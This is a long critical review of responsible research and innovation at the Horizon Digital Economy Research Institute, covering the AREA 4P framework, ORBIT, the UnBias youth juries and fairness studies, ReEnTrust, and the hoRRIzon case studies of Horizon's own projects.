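# Responsible research and innovation at the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute and its links to Oxford and ORBIT

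## The RRI framework, and how Horizon, Oxford and ORBIT came to share it

The Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute was a publicly funded research centre at the University of Nottingham that worked on digital technology and the personal data it collects. It opened in October 2009 and closed in December 2025. Its closing brochure, *Digital Economy Research* (2025), describes projects including a film whose story changed with the audience's emotions and a "memory machine" for dementia care. Horizon wanted its researchers to think about the social effects of such systems while they were still building them, an approach called responsible research and innovation (RRI).

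Horizon based its version of RRI on a framework that Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, and Bernd Stahl, then at De Montfort University in Leicester, developed in the early 2010s for research in information and communications technology (ICT). In 2017 their universities founded ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT, to train and advise researchers across the UK.

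### What RRI means

RRI grew out of public arguments over nanotechnology in the early 2000s, spread to geoengineering and synthetic biology, and reached computing later. One of its first definitions, which ORBIT also uses, comes from René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission. Von Schomberg describes RRI as a transparent process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other", with the aim of making research and products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

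"Desirable" is the hardest requirement to meet here. Von Schomberg (2013) points out in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* that states already have formal procedures for product risks, and a company must show that its product is safe and of good quality before selling it. Nobody has to show that the product does any good. Governments justify research spending by growth and jobs, and let the market determine what counts as an improvement. Von Schomberg wants public research policy to aim at benefits that people have agreed on, though he grants that uses are hard to foresee. For example, Microsoft made its Kinect sensor for home games, and surgeons later used it in keyhole operations.

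The main writers on RRI differ on how to decide what is desirable. Von Schomberg relies on the goals in the Treaty on European Union because they have democratic backing. ORBIT's *RRI Foundation Course Participant handbook* recommends the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals as a starting point. Jirotka, Stahl and colleagues declined to set a universal standard. In *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), they argued that pluralistic democracies usually lack a consensus on such questions, so RRI in computing has to be a process through which people learn to respond to one another's needs. This makes their version easy to adapt, but it also makes it hard to say when a project has failed at RRI.

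A process needs steps. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funded Horizon, adapted these into four verbs with the acronym AREA:

- **Anticipate:** describe the effects that the research might have, intended or not, without claiming to predict them.
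- **Reflect:** question the purposes and assumptions behind the work, and what nobody yet knows about it.
- **Engage:** open those questions to people outside the team.
- **Act:** use the answers to change the direction of the research.

A team that foresees a harm, discusses it with the public and then carries on exactly as planned has skipped the last step.

RRI is wider than research ethics approval, although researchers easily confuse the two. A university ethics committee mostly checks how a study treats its participants. This model comes from medical research and centres on informed consent, and ORBIT's *What is RRI?* notes a debate about how far it suits computing. Consent forms protect participants but do little for people who first meet the finished system years later. Eden, Jirotka and Stahl's *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013) found that funders did not ask about long-term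 harms either, and that grant applicants had to describe only the positive "impact" of their work.

### Why computing needed its own version

The evidence behind the framework came from a three-year EPSRC project, the Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT, which began in 2011. Jirotka led it, with Stahl as co-investigator. The team held 67 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each: 48 with academics in computing and related fields, 11 with staff of funding bodies, and 8 with people from companies, charities and professional organisations. Eden and colleagues chose to cover many branches of computing rather than examine any one closely.

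Many researchers welcomed questions that would help them reflect on their work. Others doubted that anyone could anticipate the effects of computing research. The team used the interviews and earlier work in computer ethics to identify several traits that make computing a hard case for RRI.

Software can spread around the world on the day a programmer finishes it, with little or no oversight. Computing is also part of most of ordinary life, and systems merge until nobody can draw a clear line around any one of them. The philosopher James Moor described a third feature, logical malleability. A computer can carry out almost any task that someone can express as logical operations on inputs and outputs, so a piece of code may end up in uses that its author never considered. Finally, computing has a "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a system that it is very hard to trace a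 bad outcome to any one person's decision, and open-source projects make this worse.

These traits are awkward for RRI because they make foresight both more necessary and less reliable. Jirotka and colleagues replied that computer scientists already forecast constantly, in visions, promises and hype, mostly without noticing. On this view, researchers would only be doing deliberately what they already do by habit. That seems right, but their forecasts could still be wrong.

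People in the field also told the team that they wanted more detailed guidance than four verbs, so the team crossed AREA with four aspects of a project: its process, product, purpose and people. The result is the AREA 4P framework, which some papers call AREA-Plus. ORBIT's *Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT* puts one of the traits above each column: speed above process, ubiquity above product, malleability above purpose and many hands above people. The 2017 article matches them differently, with malleability under product and the merging of technologies under purpose. The pairing is best taken as an aid to memory, since the questions in the cells do not depend on it.

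### The sixteen cells

The main questions, in shortened form, are these.

| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticipate** | Is the planned method acceptable? | Will society want the product, and is it sustainable? | Why do this research? | Does the project include the right stakeholders? |
| **Reflect** | What makes the team examine its own work? | What might follow from the product, and what is still unknown? | Is the research controversial? | Whom does it affect, and who decides? |
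| **Engage** | How can a wide group take part? | What do those people think of the product? | Is the research agenda acceptable? | Who sets priorities, and for whom? |
| **Act** | How can the project stay flexible? | What would make the product more desirable? | Is the future that the work implies a desirable one? | Who matters? |

ORBIT lists methods or possible answers under most questions. In the Anticipate row, the process cell covers the familiar subjects of laboratory safety, risk assessment, data management and ethics approval. Ethics approval is therefore one line in one of the sixteen cells. The product cell adds scenarios of plausible futures, along with energy and materials. In the purpose cell, researchers justify the work to a broad audience in plain language, and scientific curiosity counts as a reason alongside economic growth and social need. Researchers return to the people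 cell because new groups may become relevant as the research develops.

The Engage row starts with identifying who has an interest in the work and choosing how they will take part. For the product, this can mean showing the public a prototype and collecting their comments. Engagement goes further in the purpose and people cells, where the public has a say in what researchers study and who sets the priorities. ORBIT distinguishes levels of involvement, from surveys and public meetings up to giving stakeholders a place in an organisation's governance.

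In the Act row, a team can borrow agile methods from software engineering, write down why its plans changed, and revise its research question if necessary. Every column of this row also has entries for training and infrastructure, and much of that work is beyond a single project. Those entries only make sense if someone above the project takes them on. A doctoral student, for example, cannot set up a departmental ethics committee that understands computing, or persuade a funder to judge projects on their purpose.

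### One row applied to a news algorithm

Suppose a team is building an algorithm to decide which news stories each reader sees first, and trains it on readers' past clicks. (Horizon and Oxford researchers worked with internet users on algorithms of this general kind in two projects, UnBias and ReEnTrust.) The team would spend some time on the Reflect row.

Under "process", the team has to say what will make it stop and review its own work. ORBIT's suggestions include an advisory board, internal workshops and "stage gates", points where the project needs a decision before it can continue. A sensible gate here would come between testing the algorithm on old data and trying it on live readers. The team could also include a social scientist who questions technical choices as the engineers make them, a practice known as midstream modulation.

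The product questions are harder. The team can learn very little from good click predictions about what readers will know of an election after six months of personalised stories, so it would need to study the system in real use. It would also need to consider misuse, such as publishers writing headlines to game the ranking. The team is likely to overlook readers who get annoyed and leave, because they drop out of the data. Privacy by design also belongs in this cell, because a reading history can reveal a person's politics or health.

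Under purpose, the team considers whether the work is controversial on ethical, social or political grounds. An algorithm that keeps people on the site longer may share nearly all its code with one that leaves them better informed, but people will argue about the difference between them.

Under "people", the team works out who benefits, who is in control and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. Responsibility can be subject to the problem of many hands. If a false story reaches a million readers, the engineers can blame the data, the data team can blame the publisher, and the editors can say they never chose the story.

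All four cells in this row end with the question "How could you do it differently?" The team might let readers adjust the ranking, or have human editors choose what goes at the top of the page.

The grid doesn't specify which of these questions comes first, how long to spend on each, or what to do when two answers conflict, as they will. For example, a study of long-term effects needs detailed logs of what people read, but privacy by design is a reason not to keep such logs. An engineer could fairly object that the grid lists worries without providing a method.

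The designers accept much of the description. Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Responsible innovation*, present the framework as a matter of discussion and discovery "rather than a straightforward algorithm". In the 2017 article, a researcher scans the whole grid and then follows particular questions to more detailed ones, and ORBIT adds that many of the questions will not matter to every user. This is a good reason to have no fixed answers, but a weaker reason to have no order of work. A small team with a few months and sixteen cells must still choose where to start, and may well choose the cell it finds most comfortable.

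### Horizon's funding and ORBIT's founding

EPSRC paid for Horizon through three awards, which Horizon lists as follows.

| Award | Dates | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Hub | 1 October 2009 to 30 September 2015 | £12,610,085 |
| From Human Data to Personal Experience | 1 August 2015 to 31 July 2020 | £4,062,954 |
| Trusted Data Driven Products | 8 December 2020 to 7 December 2025 | £4,075,505 |

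That comes to about £20.7 million. Horizon increased its RRI work during the last award, when this core funding was roughly £0.8 million a year, compared with £2.1 million a year under the first. Horizon's doctoral training centre continues beyond this funding, and its final intake should graduate in 2029.

Horizon's connection with the framework is older than that. The University of Oxford lists the Horizon hub as a partner in the framework project, along with De Montfort and two other digital economy hubs. In *Framework for Responsible Research & Innovation in ICT*, Horizon called itself "both a partner and part of the core network". The project set out to build this network, a community of researchers interested in the ethics of computing. Both accounts name Jirotka and Stahl as the project's leaders, and neither credits Horizon with any part of the design. Horizon was part of the wider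 group involved, but Oxford and De Montfort created the framework.

ORBIT began in 2017 as a five-year EPSRC-funded project, led by Jirotka and Stahl, to build a national centre for RRI in computing. It was launched publicly at the House of Lords on 30 January 2018, according to Nulli's *Building a better IT future*. One of the speakers was Tom Rodden, then deputy chief executive of EPSRC and a professor at Nottingham, according to De Montfort University's *DMU and Oxford University to lead significant new technology ethics project*. EPSRC also created demand for such a service in 2018, when its call for new doctoral training centres made RRI training compulsory for PhD students.

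ORBIT set up a not-for-profit company, ORBIT-RRI Ltd, in 2020, and the company continued the work when the grant ended in early 2022. Its five members, who legally own and control it, are De Montfort, Oxford and three directors. Nottingham is not a member. According to ORBIT, in 2026 the company supports itself through training and consultancy, works with more than 25 UK universities, and spends any surplus on free material such as its guide to AREA 4P and a self-assessment tool. Because the company earns its income this way, it has an interest in the success of RRI, so its promise that its courses bring "measurable impact" needs independent evidence.

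Horizon brought in ORBIT as a partner on hoRRIzon, a series of three projects that began in April 2021. In these projects, Horizon interviewed its own researchers about RRI and then made a card deck from the AREA 4P framework. ORBIT's managing director, Martin de Heaver, was on the project team.

### The people who link them

Horizon's closest ties to ORBIT are through two members of ORBIT's ten-person advisory board. Derek McAuley is a former director of Horizon, and Ewa Luger, now a professor at the University of Edinburgh, took a PhD at Horizon's doctoral training centre in 2014. The board advises ORBIT but does not own it, so their membership gives Horizon a voice there but no control.

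Others changed universities. Stahl was still at De Montfort when he and Jirotka published an editorial, *The need for responsible technology*, in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* (Jirotka and Stahl, 2020). He later moved to Nottingham and joined the hoRRIzon team, and ORBIT still names him as a co-investigator. As one of the framework's designers, he brought expertise to the team's study of how Horizon's researchers fared with RRI, but his involvement also made the study somewhat less independent. Helena Webb, who had worked with Jirotka at Oxford, came to Nottingham through a Horizon scheme that moves researchers into academic posts. She persuaded the School of Computer Science to add a module on software in society.

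Jirotka stayed at Oxford, where she directs the Responsible Technology Institute and led the RRI work of a national research hub on quantum computing. The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, a research programme that shared staff and RRI work with Horizon, funded a project she led on data recorders in self-driving cars.

Elvira Perez Vallejos, at Nottingham, has worked on nearly all of these programmes. She joined Horizon in 2014 as a senior research fellow and worked on CaSMa, a project about social media data, and on UnBias. She was particularly interested in methods that let children, young people and older adults speak for themselves. About three years later she became an associate professor of digital technology for mental health at a Nottingham medical research centre, and Horizon announced in *A new role for Elvira Perez Vallejos* that she would keep collaborating with her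 old colleagues. She was later part of the hoRRIzon team, and the Digital Futures Group lists her as director of RRI at the TAS Hub. Now a professor, she chairs the "Equities Pillar" at RAi UK, the national responsible AI programme that began in 2023 and took over some of Horizon's and the TAS Hub's work on RRI.

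## Studies with internet users: UnBias and ReEnTrust

Horizon, Jirotka's group at Oxford and the University of Edinburgh ran two joint projects, both funded by EPSRC, on the algorithms that determine what people see online. UnBias ran from September 2016 to December 2018, and its successor, ReEnTrust, ran from December 2018 to May 2021. Both belong to the "engage" part of RRI because the researchers asked members of the public what they disliked about search results, news feeds and recommendations, then took the answers to people who might act on them. The researchers didn't control any of the platforms, which limited what they could do themselves.

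Nottingham led UnBias, and the three universities divided the work into four packages (UnBias, 2018). Nottingham ran youth juries, which were workshops with teenagers. Edinburgh used design workshops and hackathons to study how programmers could make algorithmic decisions fairer. Oxford observed people as they browsed. Oxford and Nottingham shared the policy work, for which they assembled a panel of professionals from industry, law, education and charities.

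### Where the youth juries came from

The juries are older than UnBias. In 2015 a children's digital rights organisation commissioned academics at Leeds and Nottingham to run them in three cities, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Youth Juries*. The Nottingham academics came from CaSMa (Citizen-centric approaches to social media analysis), a Horizon project that looked for ways to give people more control over their social media data. The CaSMa team recruited jurors and, as McAuley's *Children and the Internet inquiry* describes, used the results in evidence to a House of Lords committee. Drama students at Leeds helped to write the scenes that jurors discussed. UnBias therefore inherited the method from CaSMa, but Horizon had developed it with Leeds and 5Rights.

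Those first juries involved 216 people aged 11 to 20. In one scene, an actor playing the Internet takes a young woman shopping, and she finds that one shop already knows her shoe size and another has stored her card number. Nine juries watched live actors and seven watched recordings. Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of presentation methods for conducting youth juries*, found no major differences between the two formats, so a school could run a jury cheaply from video.

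In its *Announcement* (2017) of the 5Rights report, UnBias wrote that taking part in the juries had a "profound effect" on jurors' sense that they could make a difference. However, everyone in the study attended a jury, so there was no comparison group. In the surveys, jurors answered multiple-choice questions beforehand but mostly rated statements from 1 to 10 afterwards, which makes a change in attitude hard to measure.

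### How a jury ran

UnBias held its first wave of juries in early 2017. A facilitator used slides to introduce algorithms, and the jurors discussed examples, including a hypothetical court case about an algorithm that had harmed someone. Feedback suggested that more activities would produce more debate, so the team recruited earlier participants to an advisory group and redesigned the sessions with them. A second-wave jury took two hours, with about ten jurors, and went roughly as follows:

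1. Jurors filled in a questionnaire about what they knew and thought of the internet.
2. They mapped their online lives by sticking website logos onto a large sheet of paper.
3. The facilitator introduced algorithms with a "black box", a covered box with a slot through which data went in.
4. Jurors used cards naming types of data to discuss what companies collect, and worksheets on "filter bubbles", the idea that personalisation hides other points of view.
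5. They discussed real and invented cases of online bias, including who was to blame and who should put things right.
6. They returned to the black box and considered what kind of explanation would help them.
7. They made recommendations and filled in a second questionnaire.

*A call to action* (Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2024) reports 25 juries and 260 participants. *Youth Juries* (2018), UnBias's report to the jurors, gives 27 juries and "over 250" people. Two pilot sessions in November 2017 probably account for the difference. Most jurors were 13 to 17, though a few in the first wave were older.

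### What the jurors wanted

Most jurors (80.4%) used search engines several times a day, but about 70% said they knew a little or less about how these engines rank information. By the end of the sessions, 93.8% had come up with ideas for making the internet better for young people. UnBias also reports that 84.3% wanted more control over their personal data and 65.6% wanted more influence over how digital services are run. Fewer than half (44.8%) agreed that anyone would listen to young people about this.

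The discussions explain these figures better than the questionnaires do. Jurors liked recommendations for music and films but worried about a personalised news feed. Some resisted the algorithms by installing ad blockers or switching browsers. Jurors felt most powerless over terms and conditions, which they found long and confusing but had to accept to use a service. In *They don't really listen to people* (2019), Creswick, Dowthwaite and colleagues argue that people can't use a service autonomously if they can't understand its terms, and that young people should help to rewrite them.

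The jurors' views on transparency were the most useful result for designers. The facilitators showed them a flowchart, a piece of computer code and the equation that Facebook had used to explain its news feed. Opinions on the flowchart were mixed, and some jurors thought a company could use one to avoid explaining much. Some found the equation too vague, and others found it too hard. Few wanted the source code, and one said, "Don't release the code, release what the code does". Jurors wanted to know why an algorithm had shown them something and which of their data it had used, and they wanted a choice of formats for the explanation, such as a short video or bullet points.

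The percentages describe the participants, not British teenagers as a whole. The team recruited through newsletters and emails to schools in the Midlands, and gave each participant a shopping voucher. Dowthwaite and colleagues accept that people who signed up for the earlier juries might already have been interested in the topic. That matters a lot for a claim about what 84.3% of young people want, though it did not matter much for comparing actors with video.

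The sessions themselves also shaped the answers. People who have spent two hours being asked for ideas can usually offer one, so the 93.8% partly reflects good facilitation. The findings on filter bubbles are harder to interpret. Portillo and colleagues note that other researchers have widely questioned whether filter bubbles exist in the strong form. UnBias gave jurors worksheets about filter bubbles and then reported that jurors were worried about them, so some of that worry may have come from the worksheets. Creswick and colleagues recognise the general danger of what they call tokenism, in which adults channel young people's voices into an agenda that the adults already had.

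The complaints about terms and conditions are better supported, since jurors described their own experience and earlier studies of adults had found similar complaints. One researcher coded the transcripts of about 50 hours of recordings, and three others independently coded a random sample and found only minor discrepancies.

UnBias turned some of this material into a Fairness Toolkit, made with young people and the creative studio Proboscis. Its awareness cards help a group invent stories about how biased systems could affect them. Young people use a poster called a TrustScape to draw what they feel about the online world and what they want changed. People in industry or government then answer on a second poster, a MetaMap. This is a sensible response to the jurors' doubt that anyone would listen. In October 2018, though, the public exchange of posters was still a plan, and it depended on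 officials and companies choosing to reply.

### Five ways to be fair

The juries showed that people wanted fairer algorithms. A separate UnBias study examined what people meant by "fair". The researchers asked participants to choose the best and worst of five algorithms for sharing out a limited resource.

*It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm* (Webb, Patel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first round, in which 39 people considered how to allocate 34 coursework topics to 34 students. They chose an algorithm after seeing graphs of the outcomes, discussed their choices, then read how each algorithm worked and chose again. For eight of them, the algorithm they had liked least became their favourite. The study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the discussion. A designer who surveys users quickly and only once may get answers that they would change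 after discussing the options or learning how the algorithms work.

The second round used a revised set of algorithms. In the first scenario, 48 computer science students had to share 48 places on ten optional courses. Each student had rated every course from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy).

| Algorithm | How it allocates places |
|---|---|
| 1. Priority by grades | The student with the best grades chooses first, then the next, and so on. |
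| 2. Efficiency | It makes the sum of all the students' ratings as high as possible. |
| 3. Maximin | It makes the lowest rating that any student receives as high as possible. |
| 4. Efficiency, weighted by grades | It multiplies each rating by the student's grade average before maximising the sum. |
| 5. Maximin, weighted by grades | It finds the best possible minimum, as in 3, then maximises the weighted sum without letting anyone fall below that minimum. |

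Suppose three students could receive places they rate 7, 7 and 1, or 4, 4 and 4. The efficiency algorithm picks the first allocation because its ratings total 15 rather than 12. Maximin picks the second because its lowest rating is 4 rather than 1. Both programs work correctly, and a programmer told only to "be fair" wouldn't know which to write.

*A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms* (Webb, Davoust and colleagues, 2019) reports 106 responses, 72 collected online and the rest in focus groups in Austria and the UK. No algorithm won general agreement, even after long discussions in the focus groups. UnBias publicised this result, but it understates how much people had in common. Algorithms 3 and 5, which both protect the worst-off student, received 77% of the choices, while the two efficiency algorithms received 17%.

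Participants disagreed mainly about grades. Some thought that good students had earned priority. Others replied that grades partly reflect wealth and class, so rewarding them would deepen an existing inequality. Participants in Austria mostly rejected the use of grades and linked this to the "no one left behind" principle of Austrian schools. In the second scenario, the researchers replaced the optional courses with medical specialisms, which would largely determine a student's career. Opinion then moved towards giving strong students more priority, while support for a guaranteed minimum hardly changed.

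This means that a designer has to choose what fairness means for a particular system and state that choice. Webb and colleagues advise against carrying preferences from one setting to another, so the 77% does not justify using maximin for, say, bank loans. They also found that people identified unfair options more easily than fair ones, so a team could start by showing people the consequences of several algorithms and discarding those that they reject. The team should also watch for gaming, since one participant noticed that a student could give one option a 7 and everything else a 1. A few participants objected to using an algorithm for the decision at all, which a ranking exercise can easily miss.

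Consultation won't settle the dispute over grades, though, and somebody still has to decide and take responsibility. The study made consultation look easier than it usually is. Its participants were mainly postgraduates and professionals, only about a fifth had non-technical backgrounds, and none of them had a place at stake. The algorithms were simple enough to describe in a sentence or two. Webb and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to opaque systems, because people would judge the goal that a system optimises. That is plausible, but a system trained towards an agreed goal can still miss it.

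### ReEnTrust and its missing mediator

ReEnTrust, led by Oxford, studied how platforms could repair the loss of trust that UnBias had recorded. Horizon's *ReEnTrust* page describes two products. The first was an online tool where users could criticise a platform's algorithm, discuss it with the company and others, and receive compromise proposals from an AI mediator. Edinburgh was to develop the technology. The second was a "trust index" that would let users easily assess how far a platform deserved their trust.

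Nottingham ran three-hour workshops with 60 people, some aged 16 to 25 and others over 65. Members of the public in both age groups helped to plan the tasks and timings. In a policy brief, *Rebuilding and enhancing trust in algorithms*, the ReEnTrust team concluded that younger and older people "may have different trust needs", though 60 participants can only suggest this, and that explanations should suit their audience. The team also wanted a regulator or accredited third party to certify algorithms that significantly affect people.

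*Developing a Measure of Online Wellbeing and User Trust* (Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype of the trust index, a questionnaire with 48 items on people's online activities, confidence, wellbeing and trust. The team checked the questionnaire's parts with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows how consistently a group of questions measures the same thing. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The questions on autonomy scored 0.605 and those on competence 0.510, so the team replaced that part with different questions and planned a larger online test. Older participants had also skipped or misunderstood questions about dealing with people online.

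Even a reliable version of the questionnaire would have measured how users feel, whereas the planned index was meant to help them judge a platform. People may trust a site that misuses their data or distrust one that behaves well.

The team planned to show prototypes of its tools at a workshop in December 2019, and its policy brief mentions experiments with a mediation tool. Horizon's retrospective *Peeling back the surface* lists the workshops and the trust measure and announces an animated video, *Algorithms and Us*, but does not mention a finished mediator. Even a finished mediator would have needed a platform willing to negotiate with its users, which researchers can't supply.

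The 2024 article *A call to action* is best read as a late report on UnBias, although Horizon presents it as ReEnTrust work and ReEnTrust's Oxford researchers are among its authors. Its data come from the UnBias juries, and Portillo and colleagues acknowledge the UnBias grant but not the ReEnTrust one.

Portillo and colleagues call their method "two-way dialogue". They listened to young people, let them redesign the second wave of juries, made teaching materials in response to their concerns and sent evidence to regulators. In this case engagement changed the research, as it should under the AREA framework. But it was academics who replied to the teenagers' complaints about technology companies. The article ends with demands that companies explain their algorithms, that users get more control, and that governments enforce both.

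### From evidence to policy

By late 2018 UnBias had contributed to seven government and parliamentary inquiries. The effect of its evidence is hard to trace, and its involvement in three later policies varied.

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, often called the children's code, came into force in 2021. It requires online services that children are likely to use to give clear explanations, collect little data and set strong privacy defaults. UnBias gave evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office while it was drafting the code. Portillo and colleagues say only that the jurors' demands are "in line with" the code. This caution is appropriate because 5Rights, Barnardo's and other organisations were also pressing for better protection of children, and the code might well have looked the same without the juries.

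UnBias contributed more directly to a 2019 report on algorithmic accountability for the European Parliament. Ansgar Koene, a Horizon researcher, co-wrote it with colleagues from Oxford and experts from institutions including Inria, Purdue and the AI Now Institute. Their draft proposals, which were advice and did not bind the Parliament, included a regulator for algorithmic decisions and compulsory impact assessments before public bodies use such systems. In the final report they also warned that publishing source code often fails to give people meaningful transparency, which matches what the jurors said.

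Horizon's clearest contribution was to IEEE 7003, a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineering body IEEE. Koene chaired the working group and Liz Dowthwaite of Horizon was its secretary, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 [sic] Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* The work took seven years. IEEE approved the standard on 11 December 2024 and published it on 24 January 2025, by which time Gerlinde Weger chaired the group (IEEE, 2025). The standard covers how to choose data for checking bias, how to state the limits within which an algorithm is safe to use, and how to stop users from misreading its output. Horizon staff helped run the process that produced the standard, but this doesn't show that the juries or the fairness survey determined its content, or that companies now build fairer systems.

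The law has moved closer to what the jurors wanted since they met. Besides the children's code, the Online Safety Act 2023 gives internet companies a duty of care over content that children are likely to see. But the jurors' request for reasons has become harder to meet because of changes in technology. The juries discussed search rankings, autocomplete and news feeds in 2017 and 2018, years before chatbots became an ordinary way to look things up. A search engine can at least show a teenager which of their data affected a ranking, whereas a chatbot's developers often can't fully explain why it wrote a particular answer.

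## Interviews and case studies among Horizon's own researchers

Horizon funded short projects that its researchers planned with industrial partners, and it required every internal proposal to include a section on RRI. Applicants described the RRI problems they expected, how they would deal with them, how they would encourage the team to reflect, and which tools or frameworks they would use. The TAS Hub had similar rules for its projects.

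A rule like this ensures that each project has a plan for RRI, but researchers may write the plan to win funding and then forget it. The first hoRRIzon project, which ran from April 2021 to March 2022 (Horizon Digital Economy Research, *hoRRIzon*), looked at what happened in practice. Stahl, Portillo and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing responsible innovation*, describe it as partly a study of RRI at Horizon and partly an attempt to strengthen RRI there.

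The team interviewed 14 people online between July and September 2021: eight research fellows, three senior academics, a doctoral student, a research facilitator and a researcher at a partner organisation. All but two worked on 12-month projects. The team also followed two 12-month projects more closely, one from Horizon and one from the TAS Hub, both of which had volunteered. An advisory group of nine experts met three times.

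Stahl and colleagues point out that the interviews and the case studies revealed many of the same benefits and barriers. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because seven of the 14 interviewees came from the two case projects.

### The questionnaire and the cards

Members of both case projects filled in ORBIT's online self-assessment on their own. In the 2026 version, ORBIT's *Self Assessment Tool*, users rate 60 statements, six in each of ten areas. The areas include anticipation, reflection and engagement, along with subjects such as open science, research ethics and environmental sustainability. ORBIT's course handbook shows a version with eight areas, so the teams in 2021 may have had fewer statements to rate. One statement is that the project has ways to consider whether its technology will monitor or control people's behaviour. For each statement, the user picks one of five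 answers:

- **Unaware:** the user doesn't know how the organisation handles this.
- **Reactive:** people do it only in response to a requirement.
- **Defined:** the organisation has set out how to do it.
- **Proactive:** the organisation encourages it.
- **Strategic:** the organisation requires it of every project.

The result is a chart of the scores in each area. It is a poor measure of what a project team does, because the answers are mostly about the organisation's rules. A researcher who thinks hard about misuse has to choose a low answer if their department has no policy on it, while someone who pastes a paragraph into a compulsory form can choose the highest. Horizon's funding rule could raise a team's score in this way, whatever the team did afterwards.

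The answers resemble a five-level scale of "RRI maturity" that Stahl and others devised for companies. At level 1 an organisation is unaware of RRI, and at level 5 RRI is part of its strategy. *The responsible research and innovation (RRI) maturity model* (2017) reports tests of the scale in three industry settings. ORBIT's *RRI Maturity, and how to move up the levels* places most UK research institutions between levels 2 and 3, but gives no figures to support this.

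ORBIT also has a measure of how much RRI a project needs, called RRI intensity. De Heaver, Jirotka and colleagues, in *RRI intensity* (2020), calculate it in three steps:

1. The team estimates how close the technology will be to real use when the project ends, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). This is its technology readiness level.
2. The team works out the technology's "innovation potential", from 1 to 5. This depends on how many of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals it could affect, and whether anyone has quantified the effect.
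3. The team looks up the two scores in a table, which gives an intensity from 1 to 5.

Their example is a tool that shows parents how many data trackers a children's game contains. The tool could affect one goal, health and wellbeing, but nobody has quantified the effect, so its innovation potential is 2. It is almost ready for sale, at readiness level 8, and the table gives it an intensity of 4. The developers might then hold focus groups or juries with parents and children.

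Under this scheme, a technology with unquantified effects can need less RRI than one with quantified effects. That seems backwards, because uncertainty is a reason for more scrutiny. ORBIT's handbook swaps the two columns, which may be a correction or a misprint. Basic research at readiness level 1 that might affect two goals in unquantified ways has an intensity of 2 in the original and 5 in the handbook. De Heaver and colleagues said their method was still untested in real projects.

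Midway through the project, Horizon Digital Economy Research reported that it was also using an ORBIT "maturity assessment". This may have been the intensity measure, since ORBIT now calls its intensity calculator the "RRI Maturity tool" in *Three tools, used in this order*. Stahl and colleagues publish no scores from either ORBIT tool, so readers can't compare the two teams or see whether they improved.

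The other instrument was a workshop with the Moral-IT cards, which Lachlan Urquhart and Peter Craigon designed at Horizon and offer as a free download in *Moral-IT deck*. The cards have questions about law, privacy, security and ethics. *The Moral-IT Deck*, from the Centre for Data, Culture & Society in Edinburgh, describes how a team uses the accompanying board to rank the risks of its technology by severity and consider how likely they are. The team then plans safeguards. *ELSI NOTE 37* reports that a Japanese group has since translated the deck and simplified its wording for people who don't know the technical terms.

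A member of the hoRRIzon team moderated the online card workshops. The team had planned a second workshop to discuss the self-assessment but dropped it for lack of time. Stahl and colleagues chose these tools because they were familiar and available, and Craigon himself was on the team. The study therefore can't show whether other tools would have worked better.

Afterwards the team gave each project's leaders a summary with questions about matters such as engagement, ethics and governance. The next step was to write an RRI action plan together.

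### Consumer preferences and a counselling forum

Stahl and colleagues don't name either project. In the first, researchers were looking for a better way to record what people want from everyday goods, such as packaged food and cleaning products. Companies can't afford to make a separate version for each customer, so the researchers wanted to record how flexible people's preferences were, to help companies find versions that suited many customers. Their proposal already covered RRI in detail, including the risks that some social groups would benefit less than others and that companies would combine the new data with data they already collected passively.

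This team had its workshop near the start. Its members found the exercises very time-consuming for such a short project, but later decided they were worthwhile. The discussion helped them think about limiting harm, complete their ethics application and get it approved. The action plan was less successful because the two projects were running side by side, and the hoRRIzon team struggled to develop a plan in time for its colleagues to use it. It ended up offering its questions for a possible follow-on project. One was whether the method might discriminate between groups of people, which a team would ideally test before companies adopt it.

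The second project was building an AI system to classify harmful posts on online forums, especially those for young people. The harms included bullying, drug and alcohol abuse, and self-harm. An online counselling company supplied pseudonymised posts and gave the researchers access to its moderators, who had few tools to help them with distressing material. The team spent half the project on monthly experiments. In each, people from several disciplines examined the model's results and used their feedback to retrain it, which also gave them regular chances to change the plan.

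The workshop for this project took place about halfway through. The workshop, interviews and self-assessment raised the issue of posts by children under 13, which the project could use only with parental consent, and this is hard to get for anonymous forum users. The team and its partners changed the project's scope so that it didn't need these posts. They also planned to release the academic software openly but keep the company's versions of the models closed, because those carried a greater risk of misuse.

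Stahl and colleagues nevertheless write that their work stayed mostly theoretical and had "little immediate impact" on the case projects. The decision about under-13s is the best evidence against this. The researchers found a problem, discussed it and changed their research, which is what the "act" step of AREA requires.

It is less clear how much the cards and the questionnaire contributed to the change. The question of children's data also came up in connection with ethics approval, and an ordinary ethics committee might have insisted on the same change. Stahl and colleagues add that the change effectively removed the RRI risks from this part of the project. It removed the problem of consent, but a classifier trained without younger children's posts may be worse at recognising a ten-year-old in danger, which would matter if the company later used it to protect children of that age. "Little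 immediate impact" is a fair description of the two projects together, though slightly harsh on the second.

### Time, timing and guidance

All 14 interviewees said doing research responsibly was very important to them. Many believed it had improved their results, and one said a public involvement group had changed the direction of a project. But they understood RRI differently, and Horizon noted that many approached it through research ethics and integrity.

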